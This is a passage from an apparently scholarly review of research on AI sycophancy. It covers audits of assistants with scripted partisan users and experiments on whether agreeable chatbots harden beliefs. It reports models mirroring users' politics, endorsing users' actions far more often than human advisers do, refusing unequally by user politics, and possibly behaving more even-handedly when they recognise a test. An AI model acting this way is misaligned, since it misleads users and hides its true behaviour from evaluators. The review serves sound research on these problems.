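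Withholding memories is a crude remedy for sycophancy. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave models only memories whose text closely resembled the question, the strictest filter cut sycophancy failures from 88 to 14 percent on average. But the models failed to use helpful memories properly in 97 percent of tests, up from 20 percent. Improving what the memory records seems more promising. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's saved snippets with short summaries that covered both sides of each conversation, sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 41.0 to 12.8 percent, and the model did slightly better on a separate test of recalling past conversations.

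## Auditing assistants with scripted users

Real conversations show how a model treats real people, but those people differ in many ways at once. Auditors can avoid this problem by scripting users who differ only in their politics. This sock-puppet method, already used to audit feeds, needs a few changes for chat. Scripted users reveal their politics in writing instead of by watching videos, and the assistant generates new text that someone has to read and score. The auditor also has to decide how to interpret refusals.

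### The same question from different users

Timoneda modelled his audit on experiments in which researchers send employers job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. On abortion, each scripted user held one of five positions, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user greeted the assistant, mentioned a coming election and gave an opinion over four messages. The strongly conservative user ended by calling for abortion to be "completely illegal, no exceptions". Every user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice, whatever the assistant had said. In a comparison group, the user asked the question without revealing anything first.

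Timoneda used the same procedure for Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza. He ran 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and user, for a total of 7,500. The small talk was about the topic, so this is mainly a test of whether an assistant agrees with an opinion the user has just expressed. The exception is a question about gun control at the end of the abortion conversations, which tests whether the user's views on one issue affect answers about another.

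Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether each answer took a position and, if it did, scored it from 0 to 10. On abortion, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases. An answer that described both sides without choosing one counted as a refusal, and Timoneda analysed refusals separately instead of scoring them as 5. When DeepSeek took a position on abortion, its answers moved 1.53 points towards the user for each step along the range of five users. Scoring its refusals as 5 would cut that figure to 0.36.

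### Results by system and topic

The table shows how often each system took a position on abortion with users at either end of the range, and how far its positions moved per step. The last column gives its average score on climate change with strong sceptics, where 10 is the position that warming is mainly caused by humans and is a serious threat.

| System | Took a position with strong conservatives | Took a position with strong liberals | Shift towards user per step | Climate score with strong sceptics |
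|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 90% | 0.79 | 9.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 5% | 0.30 | 9.82 |
| Grok 4.3 | 14% | 24% | 0.73 | 6.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 26% | 1.53 | 9.97 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9% | 31% | 0.43 | 9.97 |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | none | 9.47 |

GPT's average position on abortion ranged from 4.8 with strong conservatives to 8.4 with strong liberals. This shift is the most secure of the abortion results because it remains even if every refusal is assigned the score that would weaken it most. DeepSeek's positions shifted far more, from 0.1 to 8.2, but it rarely took one. If the table's percentages apply independently to each user, a strong conservative and a strong liberal who each asked DeepSeek once would both get a position only about 4 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for GPT.

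Mistral's answers favoured legal abortion with everyone, though more strongly with liberals. Grok's answers averaged 0.1 with strong conservatives and 4.1 with strong liberals, so they leaned slightly towards restriction even with strong liberals. Claude gave some strong conservatives a liberal answer and others a conservative one. It took a position with too few other users to tell whether its answers shifted.

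Assistants that refused at the end had not always stayed neutral before then. Each had already replied to four messages in which the user gave opinions, and Timoneda had the judges score those replies too. DeepSeek's reply to the fourth message averaged 2.9 when the user was a strong conservative and 6.9 when the user was a strong liberal. Mistral's averaged 3.7 and 8.3.

The systems did not always behave the same way on Catalan independence. DeepSeek refused only 35 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent on abortion, and its average position ran from 1.7 with strong unionists to 9.8 with strong supporters of independence. Claude refused 96 percent of the time, with no difference between users. Grok favoured Catalonia staying in Spain whoever asked, but it took a position 56 percent of the time with strong unionists and only 5 percent of the time with strong supporters of independence.

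All six systems agreed with the user about pizza, so Timoneda concludes that those that stay neutral on abortion can mirror users and that their restraint is a policy. The pizza result does establish that they can mirror users, but their restraint on politics could be either a deliberate choice by the developer or a side effect of training.

All six systems condemned Nazism, even to a user who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly. On climate change, Gemma refused to answer about half of the sceptics' questions, and only Grok strayed from the scientific consensus. Grok averaged 9.6 out of 10 with users who had revealed nothing, but about a quarter of its answers to sceptics called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. In an extra test on vaccine safety, which only one judge scored, its answers to moderate sceptics averaged 3.7. An established scientific answer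 therefore prevents most mirroring in some systems but not all.

Grok also changed between releases. Timoneda ran the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before the main study. When Grok 3 took a position, it averaged 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives, so it accommodated both sides. Grok 4.3 averaged 4.4 with strong liberals and 3.6 with moderate conservatives, but still agreed with strong conservatives, averaging 0.8. With refusals scored as 5, the overall averages would have been 5.1 and 4.7, and the change would have been easy to miss. The Grok 3 averages rest on only 34 and 20 answers, and nobody can collect more because the model is no longer available.

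These results don't support a general claim that assistants place each user in an echo chamber. On abortion, GPT was the only system that both answered most users and shifted towards their views. The same person could get agreement from one product and a refusal from another, and an update could change either. Any claim about mirroring needs to specify the system, version, topic and kind of user.

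### Politics in the wording

Timoneda's users all asked the question in the same words, but people with different politics often choose different words. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether these differences in wording affect a model's answers. Their dataset, POLI-SHIFT, covers ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, though not every topic in every country. They tested ten models, seven of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

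One part of the study changed only the loaded terms in a question. For example, a question about British military aid referred either to "the Ukrainian government" and Russia's "unprovoked invasion" or to "the Kiev regime" and Russia's "special military operation". Models answered on a five-point scale and, separately, in up to 50 words of free text. All ten models shifted towards the side whose terms the question used, and their answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points. Changing the terms moved answers to the opposite side of the issue in 16.9 percent of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2 percent for the three closed models.

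Another part changed the assumptions in the question, which produced a larger gap of 1.14 points. This result is harder to interpret because the two versions made different claims. A model asked how immigration depresses wages, or how immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive, will probably explain whichever claim it was given. Both answers leave the user's assumption unchallenged, but neither is evidence that the model's position on immigration policy has changed.

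Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also put short biographies before neutral survey questions, combining political ideology with race, gender, age and education. The gap between answers to self-described liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6. The other characteristics made little difference. Similarly, *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* found that indirect clues to a user's party had little effect on which sources models cited. The researchers left Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite out of the biography comparison because it gave usable ratings for only 59 percent of the prompts. It more often failed to answer when the user was conservative, so unequal refusals are not limited to the systems Timoneda tested.

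Models do not consistently accommodate one political side more than the other. Compared with neutral survey questions, terms and assumptions from the broadly liberal side moved answers by 0.74 points on average, while those from the other side moved them by 0.23. Törnberg and Schimmel found the reverse when they varied who claimed to be asking: answers shifted much more for conservatives.

Developers run their own tests of political even-handedness. As Timoneda describes them, OpenAI writes about 500 prompts in five versions with different slants and grades the answers for bias, while Anthropic gives Claude paired prompts that ask for opposing positions. Both tests use single messages and vary the slant of the prompt but not the user. They probably still detect some mirroring, since the POLI-SHIFT results suggest that models respond to the slant of a question. But they would miss an assistant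 that answers a neutral question differently because of what the user said earlier or what is in its stored memory. Timoneda also points out that neither OpenAI's published rules for its models nor Anthropic's account of its test explains how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

### Persona accounts on ChatGPT

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) audited the ChatGPT product that people use, through new accounts running GPT-4o. The researchers invented one user with typically Republican views and one with typically Democratic views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes. They gave ChatGPT each user's views, without naming a party, either through custom instructions or by getting it to save them to memory. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats.

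Repeating the statements up to ten times did not get the views into ChatGPT's memory, so the researchers began discussing each view with it. ChatGPT saved the Democratic user's support for abortion rights after eight messages, and then their support for gun control after one. For the Republican user, it answered 20 messages against diversity programmes with counterarguments, and saved the view only when the researchers told it directly to remember it. One account per side is too few to show that memory favours either party, especially as the conversations differed. But an auditor can't assume that an assistant will save an opinion to memory just because a scripted user has expressed it.

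Some answers matched the user's politics closely. Asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested border security and local school choice to the Republican user with custom instructions, and electoral reform and clean energy to the Democratic one. Asked about improving the world, it gave the Republican user suggestions that included church programmes and enforcing immigration laws. Answers about the effects of climate change were very similar, and the choice of news stories had no clear connection to politics.

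To compare answers numerically, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The average word overlap was 0.24 between answers to the Republican and Democratic accounts with memory, and 0.23 between the Republican user's answers with memory and with custom instructions. By this measure, answers to the same Republican user differed about as much as answers to users from opposite parties. Word overlap is a crude measure, but the researchers also asked most of the questions only once per condition, so chance may explain many of the differences they describe. Chance is a less likely explanation for ChatGPT suggesting border security as a way to improve the world. The study is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT's stored information could bring politics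 into unrelated answers, but it can't show how often this happened.

### Who the model thinks is asking

Scripted users may also affect the behaviour that auditors want to measure. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that standard tests of political bias partly measure how a model adapts to the person it infers is testing it. They gave models a survey question with no information about the asker and had them describe who was probably asking. Of 353 replies, 94 percent described a researcher, pollster or academic, often citing the multiple-choice format.

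The researchers also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the models knew nothing about the asker, they chose the Democrat-favoured answer 75 percent of the time. That figure was 87 percent when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat and 19 percent for a self-described conservative Republican. If models adapt to these guesses, a user who reveals nothing is not a neutral baseline.

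It is less clear how much of the models' usual left lean this explains. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's account of what the asker wants may not reflect what produces its answers. When they told models that the asker was an ordinary American or a retiree, answers moved to the right by only about 0.03, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican. If the lean came mainly from treating the asker as a researcher, the ordinary American label should have made a bigger difference.

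A model might also treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel think this explains some of the shift but not all of it, partly because the models that leaned furthest left also moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80. But they tested only six models, and because they measured each shift from the model's own starting point, some correlation would appear if the label brought all the models to a similar position.

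This problem matters less when comparing liberals with conservatives than when comparing either with a user who reveals nothing. All of Timoneda's scripted users wrote in the same format, so any guess based on the format should apply equally to liberals and conservatives.

A model might detect that a scripted user is not a real person. Timoneda's users sent their next message regardless of the reply, so they could accuse an assistant of hedging on gun control after it had answered plainly. A model that recognised the script might be more even-handed than usual, and the audit would then understate how much the model mirrors real users. Timoneda checked whether the systems could place users on a political scale, and when they gave an answer, they generally got the order right. Timoneda did not check whether the systems took the users for real people.

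### Scripts, judges and products

Few people state their politics as plainly as these scripts do. This matters because in Jain and colleagues' study, answers moved closer to a student's politics only to the extent that the model could infer them. Like the sock puppets used to audit feeds, scripted users can't be used to measure how often real users give such clear signals. They may also miss weaker cues that build up over months.

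The judges are another source of error. Timoneda's two judges agreed 93.9 percent of the time on whether an answer took a position, and he left disputed answers out of the analysis of positions. Both judges were also audited systems, so he repeated the analysis using each judge alone, and the main results held.

Timoneda's comparison of the judges with human coding was limited. He had himself scored 700 answers about abortion from a pilot study of an earlier GPT release. The judges classified most of these as refusals or disagreed about them, which left 145 scores to compare. The judges' average was within one point of his score for 78 percent of those. The pilot system never produced an argument for restricting abortion, so this check provides little evidence of how well the judges score conservative answers.

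The judges clearly misscored some one-word answers because they saw each answer without the conversation around it. When a system answered "Yes" to the question of whether Nazism was evil, one judge often gave it 5 and the other 0, although in context it deserved a 10. Timoneda corrected these scores, which would otherwise have made Gemma and Grok appear to soften their condemnation under pressure.

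The gun-control result has the same problem. Grok was the only system whose answers on guns varied with the user's view of abortion. It said "Yes" to free access to guns in 35 percent of its answers to strong opponents of abortion and never to supporters of abortion rights. But one judge scored a bare "Yes" and a bare "No" the same, and by that judge's scores alone the pattern is not significant.

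Claude's replies to the strongly conservative user's last message averaged 3.0, which Timoneda describes as accommodation. But the user had just rejected all exceptions, and every reply argued for some, such as rape or ectopic pregnancy. The score correctly records a restrictive position, but it can mislead because it doesn't show that Claude was disagreeing with the user.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three judges, whose median score was within one point of the human consensus on 95 percent of 200 answers from open-weight models. The judges agreed less about the closed models' answers. How often loaded terms seemed to reverse a model's position in free text also varied by judge, ranging from 7.8 to 20.5 percent for the open-weight models.

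Most of these audits also tested models outside the consumer apps. Timoneda reached GPT, Claude and Grok through their APIs, the interfaces programmers use, and ran the other three models locally. A consumer app adds its own instructions, filters and often memory, which may help explain why Wang and colleagues got more varied answers from people's own accounts. Gemma's refusals are weak evidence about Google's Gemini app, which uses different models. None of these audits put the same script through both an API and the matching app, so the size of any difference in results is unknown.

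All of these audits measure assistants' answers, not whether they change users' beliefs. GPT's answers to strong conservatives averaged 4.8, close to a compromise, although the scripted user wanted a total ban. Those answers were more conservative than the ones liberals received, but more moderate than the user's own opinion. A real person who read one might become more moderate, hold their original view more strongly or not change at all. DeepSeek's near-complete agreement with strong conservatives seems more likely to reinforce a real user's beliefs.

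## What one conversation with an agreeable assistant does to beliefs

Most experiments on whether agreeable assistants harden people's beliefs cover a single conversation, and their results seem to conflict. Much of the conflict arises because some researchers instructed a chatbot to agree with participants, while others used one that behaved like an ordinary product.

### How agreement can pass for evidence

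Users can become overconfident even if they don't want flattery. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe a user who reasons correctly from the evidence but misjudges where it came from. The user tells an assistant what they suspect, the assistant offers examples that fit, and the user treats each example as independent evidence.

The mistake is easiest to follow in odds. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a certain food gives them headaches. They mention this to an assistant, which describes a similar case. If they think such a case is twice as likely to come up when the suspicion is right as when it is wrong, they should double their odds, from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1. After three such replies the calculation is

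1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8

so the odds are 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent. But an assistant that looks for matching cases would have found them whether or not the food was to blame. Each reply should have left the odds unchanged, and the person should still think the chance is even.

Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result. Let h be a possible explanation, d₀ what the user knows at the start, and d₁ the assistant's example. Suppose users mention explanations in proportion to how likely they find them, and the assistant draws its example from whichever explanation the user mentioned. Then

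average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

On average, users find each explanation exactly as credible after the reply as before it, so as a group they get no closer to the truth. But with repeated examples, each user becomes surer of the explanation they happened to mention. An unbiased assistant would draw its examples from the world instead, and with enough examples users would settle on the explanation that fits the world best.

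This argument applies even to users with no confirmation bias, as long as they overlook the assistant's tendency to agree. Real users may or may not overlook it.

### A number puzzle

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out its rule. Over three rounds with a chatbot running GPT-5.1, they stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 and received another sequence. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 suggests narrower rules, such as numbers that go up by two. Someone who guesses this and then sees 8-10-12 will probably become more confident, although the sequence fits both rules. A sequence such as 2-8-14 would show that the guess is wrong, because its numbers are all even but don't go up by two.

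The table shows how often people found the rule and how much their confidence changed between the first and last rounds.

| What the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that broke the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences that fitted the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

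People who used the default chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. In another group, whose chatbot was told to praise their thinking, 11.8 percent found the rule.

People who saw confirming sequences were not significantly less likely to find the rule than people who saw disconfirming ones, but the two groups' confidence moved in opposite directions. Random sequences helped mostly by showing people that their first guess was wrong. About 70 percent of that group still didn't find the rule, but they no longer believed the guess.

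More people dropped out of the random group, where 16.1 percent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent of those who saw confirming sequences. Counting a similar share of the random group as failures would lower its discovery rate to about 25 percent, still far above the rate with the default chatbot.

The puzzle matches the theory closely, but it is unlike most conversations with an assistant. People don't have long-held opinions about a number sequence, and participants' only evidence came from the chatbot. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that political and social beliefs may be harder to shift, but also suggest that the effect could be stronger for such beliefs.

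### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied political beliefs in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, another with a chatbot instructed to question them, and a third with a chatbot given no special instructions. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. Everyone rated their position on gun control, and how certain they were of it, before and after the conversation.

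The second experiment used GPT-5 and extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Across the experiments, brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. This is belief reinforcement in the strict sense, and it happened on subjects many Americans already have firm views about.

The third experiment tested which part of sycophancy produced these effects. Some of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others only validated people or disagreed with them. The one-sided facts were mainly responsible for the changes in how extreme and certain people's opinions were, while validation mainly affected how much they enjoyed the conversation. This fits Batista and Griffiths' account, in which selected evidence causes the harm. A developer could therefore remove the compliments from an assistant's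 answers without making them much less likely to harden opinions.

Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. People who don't notice a slant have no reason to discount the evidence they receive, and Batista and Griffiths' argument depends on people making the mistake of not discounting it.

The abstract of the first version says that disagreeable chatbots made attitudes less extreme and less certain, but Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, summarise the same research as finding that chatbots explicitly instructed to agree or disagree "sometimes" shifted attitudes. Both descriptions could be accurate if the effect appears in the combined results but not for every topic or measure. The size of the effect also depends on the comparison group. The difference between an agreeing and a disagreeing chatbot combines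 two effects, so it will usually be larger than the difference between either one and a chat about pets.

The experiments show that a sycophantic assistant can harden political opinions in one conversation, but Conlon and Schwardmann also report that the standard models of the time, when tested, had no effect on political attitudes. The second result may matter more for the echo-chamber claim, because few people use an assistant instructed to validate their politics.

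### Personal quarrels

People usually have less fixed opinions about a recent argument with a friend than about gun control. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first compared how often 11 models and human advisers endorsed what a person had done. It reports that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This figure is a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase.

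In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, humans who took a clear stance on general requests for advice endorsed the person's action 39 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 77 to 94 percent, about 48 percentage points higher on average, so the models endorsed users more than twice as often as humans did. This gap is much larger than a relative increase of 49 percent, which would have raised the rate only to about 58 percent.

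These rates exclude replies that took no clear stance, which were the majority for humans and for every model. GPT-4o endorsed the user in 91 percent of the replies in which it took a stance, but in only 19 percent of all its replies. Humans endorsed the user in 12 percent of all their replies. The models were still more agreeable than people, but the size of the gap depends heavily on whether replies without a clear stance are counted.

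Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had judged the person in the wrong. They read a reply that either supported or criticised the person's behaviour, then rated how far they were in the right on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who read the supportive reply rated themselves about 2 points higher in one experiment and 1.5 points higher in the other. It made no significant difference whether the reply was warm or neutral, or whether participants thought a human or an AI system had written it.

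In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, sending it eight messages each. Those who talked to the supportive version rated themselves 1.04 points higher on being in the right than those who talked to the critical one. Their willingness to apologise or try to repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower. One reason may be that the supportive version mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10 percent of its replies.

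The differences are large for such short conversations, but both chatbots had instructions to take a side. One had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The study had no neutral chatbot and no group that skipped the conversation, and participants rated themselves only afterwards. The same results could therefore have appeared if the critical chatbot lowered people's confidence and the supportive one left it unchanged. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral chatbot hard to design. A group that had no conversation would have avoided this problem.

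The supportive chatbot may have been close to an ordinary product. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations to continue, without the special instructions, both endorsed users about as often as the supportive version did. However, the conversations contained earlier replies from the experimental chatbots, which may have influenced what the models wrote next. If ordinary assistants are this supportive, the experiment shows how much people's judgements would differ if they talked to a harsh critic instead, but not how much they would differ if they talked to nobody.

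### Ordinary assistants compared with no conversation

Conlon and Schwardmann did include decisions made without a conversation. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how much to invest in stocks or what a company would earn. For each decision, people first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or chatted for a few minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. For some decisions the chatbot's instructions imitated the style of a consumer product, and for others it was also instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning.

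The product-like chatbot was sycophantic. About 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it agreed more than it disagreed on all 30 tasks. But it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Their choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chat, and the chat narrowed this gap by 0.22, or roughly a fifth. Both sides moved towards the middle by similar amounts. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 percent expected the gap to widen.

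When the chatbot had extra instructions to support the user, 77 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's view. The gap between people's views was then about the same as without a chat. More sycophancy therefore removed the moderating effect, but it did not push people further apart than having no chat at all.

Part of the narrowing may have occurred because three tasks offered only two options, so anyone who changed their mind for any reason had to move towards the other side. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with people's certainty about which option was better, the gap still narrowed, but by 0.13 standard deviations instead of 0.22.

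A conversation can also reinforce a belief by making people more certain of it. People who had used the product-like chatbot were more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but they did not become more confident that the right answer lay on the side they had first favoured. On tasks with a correct answer, their choices were also more accurate. Increased confidence alone therefore does not show that a conversation reinforced the original belief, because people may have become more confident in a different answer.

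This is the best evidence that an ordinary assistant can moderate people's views, but it comes from decisions that participants had first considered a few minutes earlier. Only a few of the tasks were about public policy, and none involved the kind of partisan issue that Rathje and colleagues studied. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are at stake.

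### When users expect agreement

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation reverses an assumption in Batista and Griffiths' theory. If users know that assistants tend to agree, they can allow for it and still get useful information from the replies.

For example, suppose an assistant supports users 90 percent of the time when they are right and 60 percent of the time when they are wrong. For a user who knows this, support is worth only 90/60, or 1.5 to 1. Starting from even odds, it raises the probability that the user is right to 60 percent. Opposition is less common, but it is worth 40/10, or 4 to 1 against the user, and lowers the probability to 20 percent. The assistant supports three users in four, so the average probability afterwards is

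0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

Overall, the assistant's sycophancy has not pushed users towards their original beliefs, and its replies have still helped them tell right beliefs from wrong ones. Two users who start with different opinions will tend to move closer together because they are learning from the same source. A user who trusted the assistant too much and treated its support as 4 to 1 evidence would be 80 percent confident in their belief after a single reply.

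Some evidence supports this explanation. The choices of people who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than those of less frequent users, as one would expect if experience teaches people to discount agreement. But frequent users may differ in other ways. The explanation also fits poorly with Rathje and colleagues' finding that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who thought the adviser was more objective were influenced more by its support, so failing to notice the slant seems to matter.

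A simpler explanation may be that users saw more opposing points here than in the number puzzle, so an ordinary chatbot moderated their decisions here but inflated their confidence there. More than a third of the considerations that Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot raised went against the user's leaning. In the puzzle, the default chatbot seems to have offered mostly sequences that fitted the user's guess, so people had little reason to abandon it. An assistant can agree with a user and still mention enough opposing points to change their mind.

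### A direct comparison of degrees of agreement

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini on subjects closer to politics. They asked 200 people to discuss stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They instructed one version to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to agree mildly and one to agree strongly, and gave the fourth no special instructions. Each person used one version throughout and rated their opinion and confidence before and after each discussion.

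The table shows the percentage of discussions in which people's opinions moved further from the neutral point, and the percentage in which their confidence fell.

| Version | Opinion strengthened | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| No special instructions | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mild agreement | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strong agreement | 26.4% | 9.7% |

Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. Neither the size of this rise nor how often people changed their opinions differed significantly between versions. Strong agreement therefore didn't visibly harden views more than the ordinary model did. But with only about 50 people using each version, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

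The clearest contrast was that the odds of a discussion reducing someone's confidence were about five times as high with the accuracy-first version as with the ordinary one, although the confidence interval was wide (1.9 to 13.6). The test across all four versions fell just short of significance after correction for the number of outcomes. The contrast suggests that an ordinary assistant may affect people's certainty more by failing to raise doubts that a more critical assistant would raise than by making them more certain. The study had no comparison group that skipped the conversation, so it can't show whether the general rise in confidence came from the chatbots or from spending several minutes thinking about the topic.

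The ordinary model was already fairly sycophantic. On one set of two-option questions, where 50 percent would indicate no tendency to follow the user, it gave the user's answer 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 54.8 percent for the accuracy-first version and 89.5 percent for the strongly agreeing one. Comparing an ordinary assistant with a more agreeable version therefore tests the effect of additional sycophancy, which could be small even if the ordinary amount matters.

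### Whether people want more agreement

These experiments also bear on whether user approval pushes developers towards sycophancy. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the quality of supportive replies 9 to 15 percent higher and were about 13 percent more willing to return to the chatbot that gave them.

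Both studies compared agreement with opposition, so they can't show whether people want more agreement than they already get. The studies that included something close to an ordinary assistant found that people don't. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the accuracy-first version lower for respect and satisfaction than the other three, but did not rate the sycophantic versions above the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the product-like one.

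User approval may therefore keep assistants about as agreeable as they are now rather than make them more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found no increase in sycophancy since 2024. But all of the models gave more supporting than opposing considerations, and a developer who made a model less agreeable might still lose approval. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version, which people liked least, finished with the right answer 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the ordinary version.

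People may dislike the way an assistant disagrees more than the disagreement itself. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both the tone and the content of the replies, so their study can't separate the effects of the two. If, as Rathje and colleagues' third experiment suggests, validation makes conversations enjoyable and one-sided facts harden opinions, an assistant could perhaps be warm towards users and still give them both sides.

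### Chatbots that disagree

An assistant that argues against its user should have the opposite effect to a sycophantic one, if it keeps arguing. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring the opinions of both user and assistant. The researchers asked 266 Americans for their view on one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some then spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which had instructions to start from the opposite position. A control group read a statement of the opposing case and could search the web.

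GPT-4o changed its position more than the people did. On a five-point scale, people's opinions moved by 0.87 points on average, barely more than the 0.75 in the control group, while GPT-4o's position moved by 1.19 points. When GPT-4o also had the person's background, self-description and original argument, it moved by 1.48 points and the person by 0.93. In 89 of the 166 debates, the two positions came closer together mainly because GPT-4o moved, and in 36 mainly because the person did.

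The figures for people count movement in either direction, so they include random variation as well as persuasion. The chatbot's final position is the rating the model gave the topic when asked after the debate, and this may not match how the chatbot sounded to the user. But the result suggests instructions to disagree may not protect a user from agreement for long. Participants did not rate the personalised chatbot as more sycophantic than the standard one, even though its position moved further.

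Other experiments found larger changes in people's opinions. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that an opposing chatbot shifted opinions more than the other two types tested. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), people talked to one of six language models for about ten minutes, and 44 percent said the conversation had changed their views on American political issues. People may misjudge such changes, but the study also measured attitudes. The shifts tended to resemble those from deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue using balanced information. This resemblance would be surprising if the models had simply repeated each person's opinion.

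A chatbot can also reduce hostility between parties without changing anyone's position. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with GPT-4.1. The chatbot presented itself as a supporter of the participant's party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The researchers used conversations with an agreeing chatbot from the participant's own party as the baseline, which they regard as the usual kind of political conversation.

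Before the conversations, people rated their own party 47.5 points warmer than the other party on average. Compared with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them reduced this gap by 5.3 points, mostly by making them warmer towards the other party. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them reduced it by 3.1 points, mostly by making them cooler towards their own party.

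Participants' own positions were no more extreme after talking to the agreeing chatbot from their own party than after talking to the other three versions. This is evidence against a quick echo-chamber effect and contrasts with Rathje and colleagues' results. But the conversations lasted at most four exchanges, and people chose issues that mattered to them, on which their opinions may have been especially firm. Kim and colleagues also had no control group without a chatbot, so they could not detect a change that all four versions produced equally.

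The two studies that followed participants for about a month had different results. Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,627 of their participants again after at least four weeks, and almost all the differences had disappeared. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment by Walter in which a six-minute conversation with GPT-4o had a more lasting effect. One version of the chatbot used a prepared list of arguments to encourage moderate views on a highly polarised American issue, while the other confirmed what people already thought. People who used the moderating version held less polarised views afterwards, and a smaller difference remained a month later. Some of that difference could have arisen because the confirming chatbot hardened opinions, rather than because the moderating one softened them.

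## What happens over weeks of use

Most of these experiments tested a single conversation, but people return to assistants for months, and small effects might compound over that time. Suppose someone suspects that a colleague is undermining them and asks an assistant about a curt email. The assistant agrees that the email sounds hostile. The user feels understood and comes back the next day to ask how to handle a colleague who is undermining them. The user now assumes what they only suspected the day before, and an assistant that answers the question as asked will build on that assumption. This gives the user more reason to return, with more assumptions built into the next question.

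This loop runs only if agreement makes people trust the assistant more or use it more often. Even then, a frank talk with the colleague could end it.

### A model of the loop

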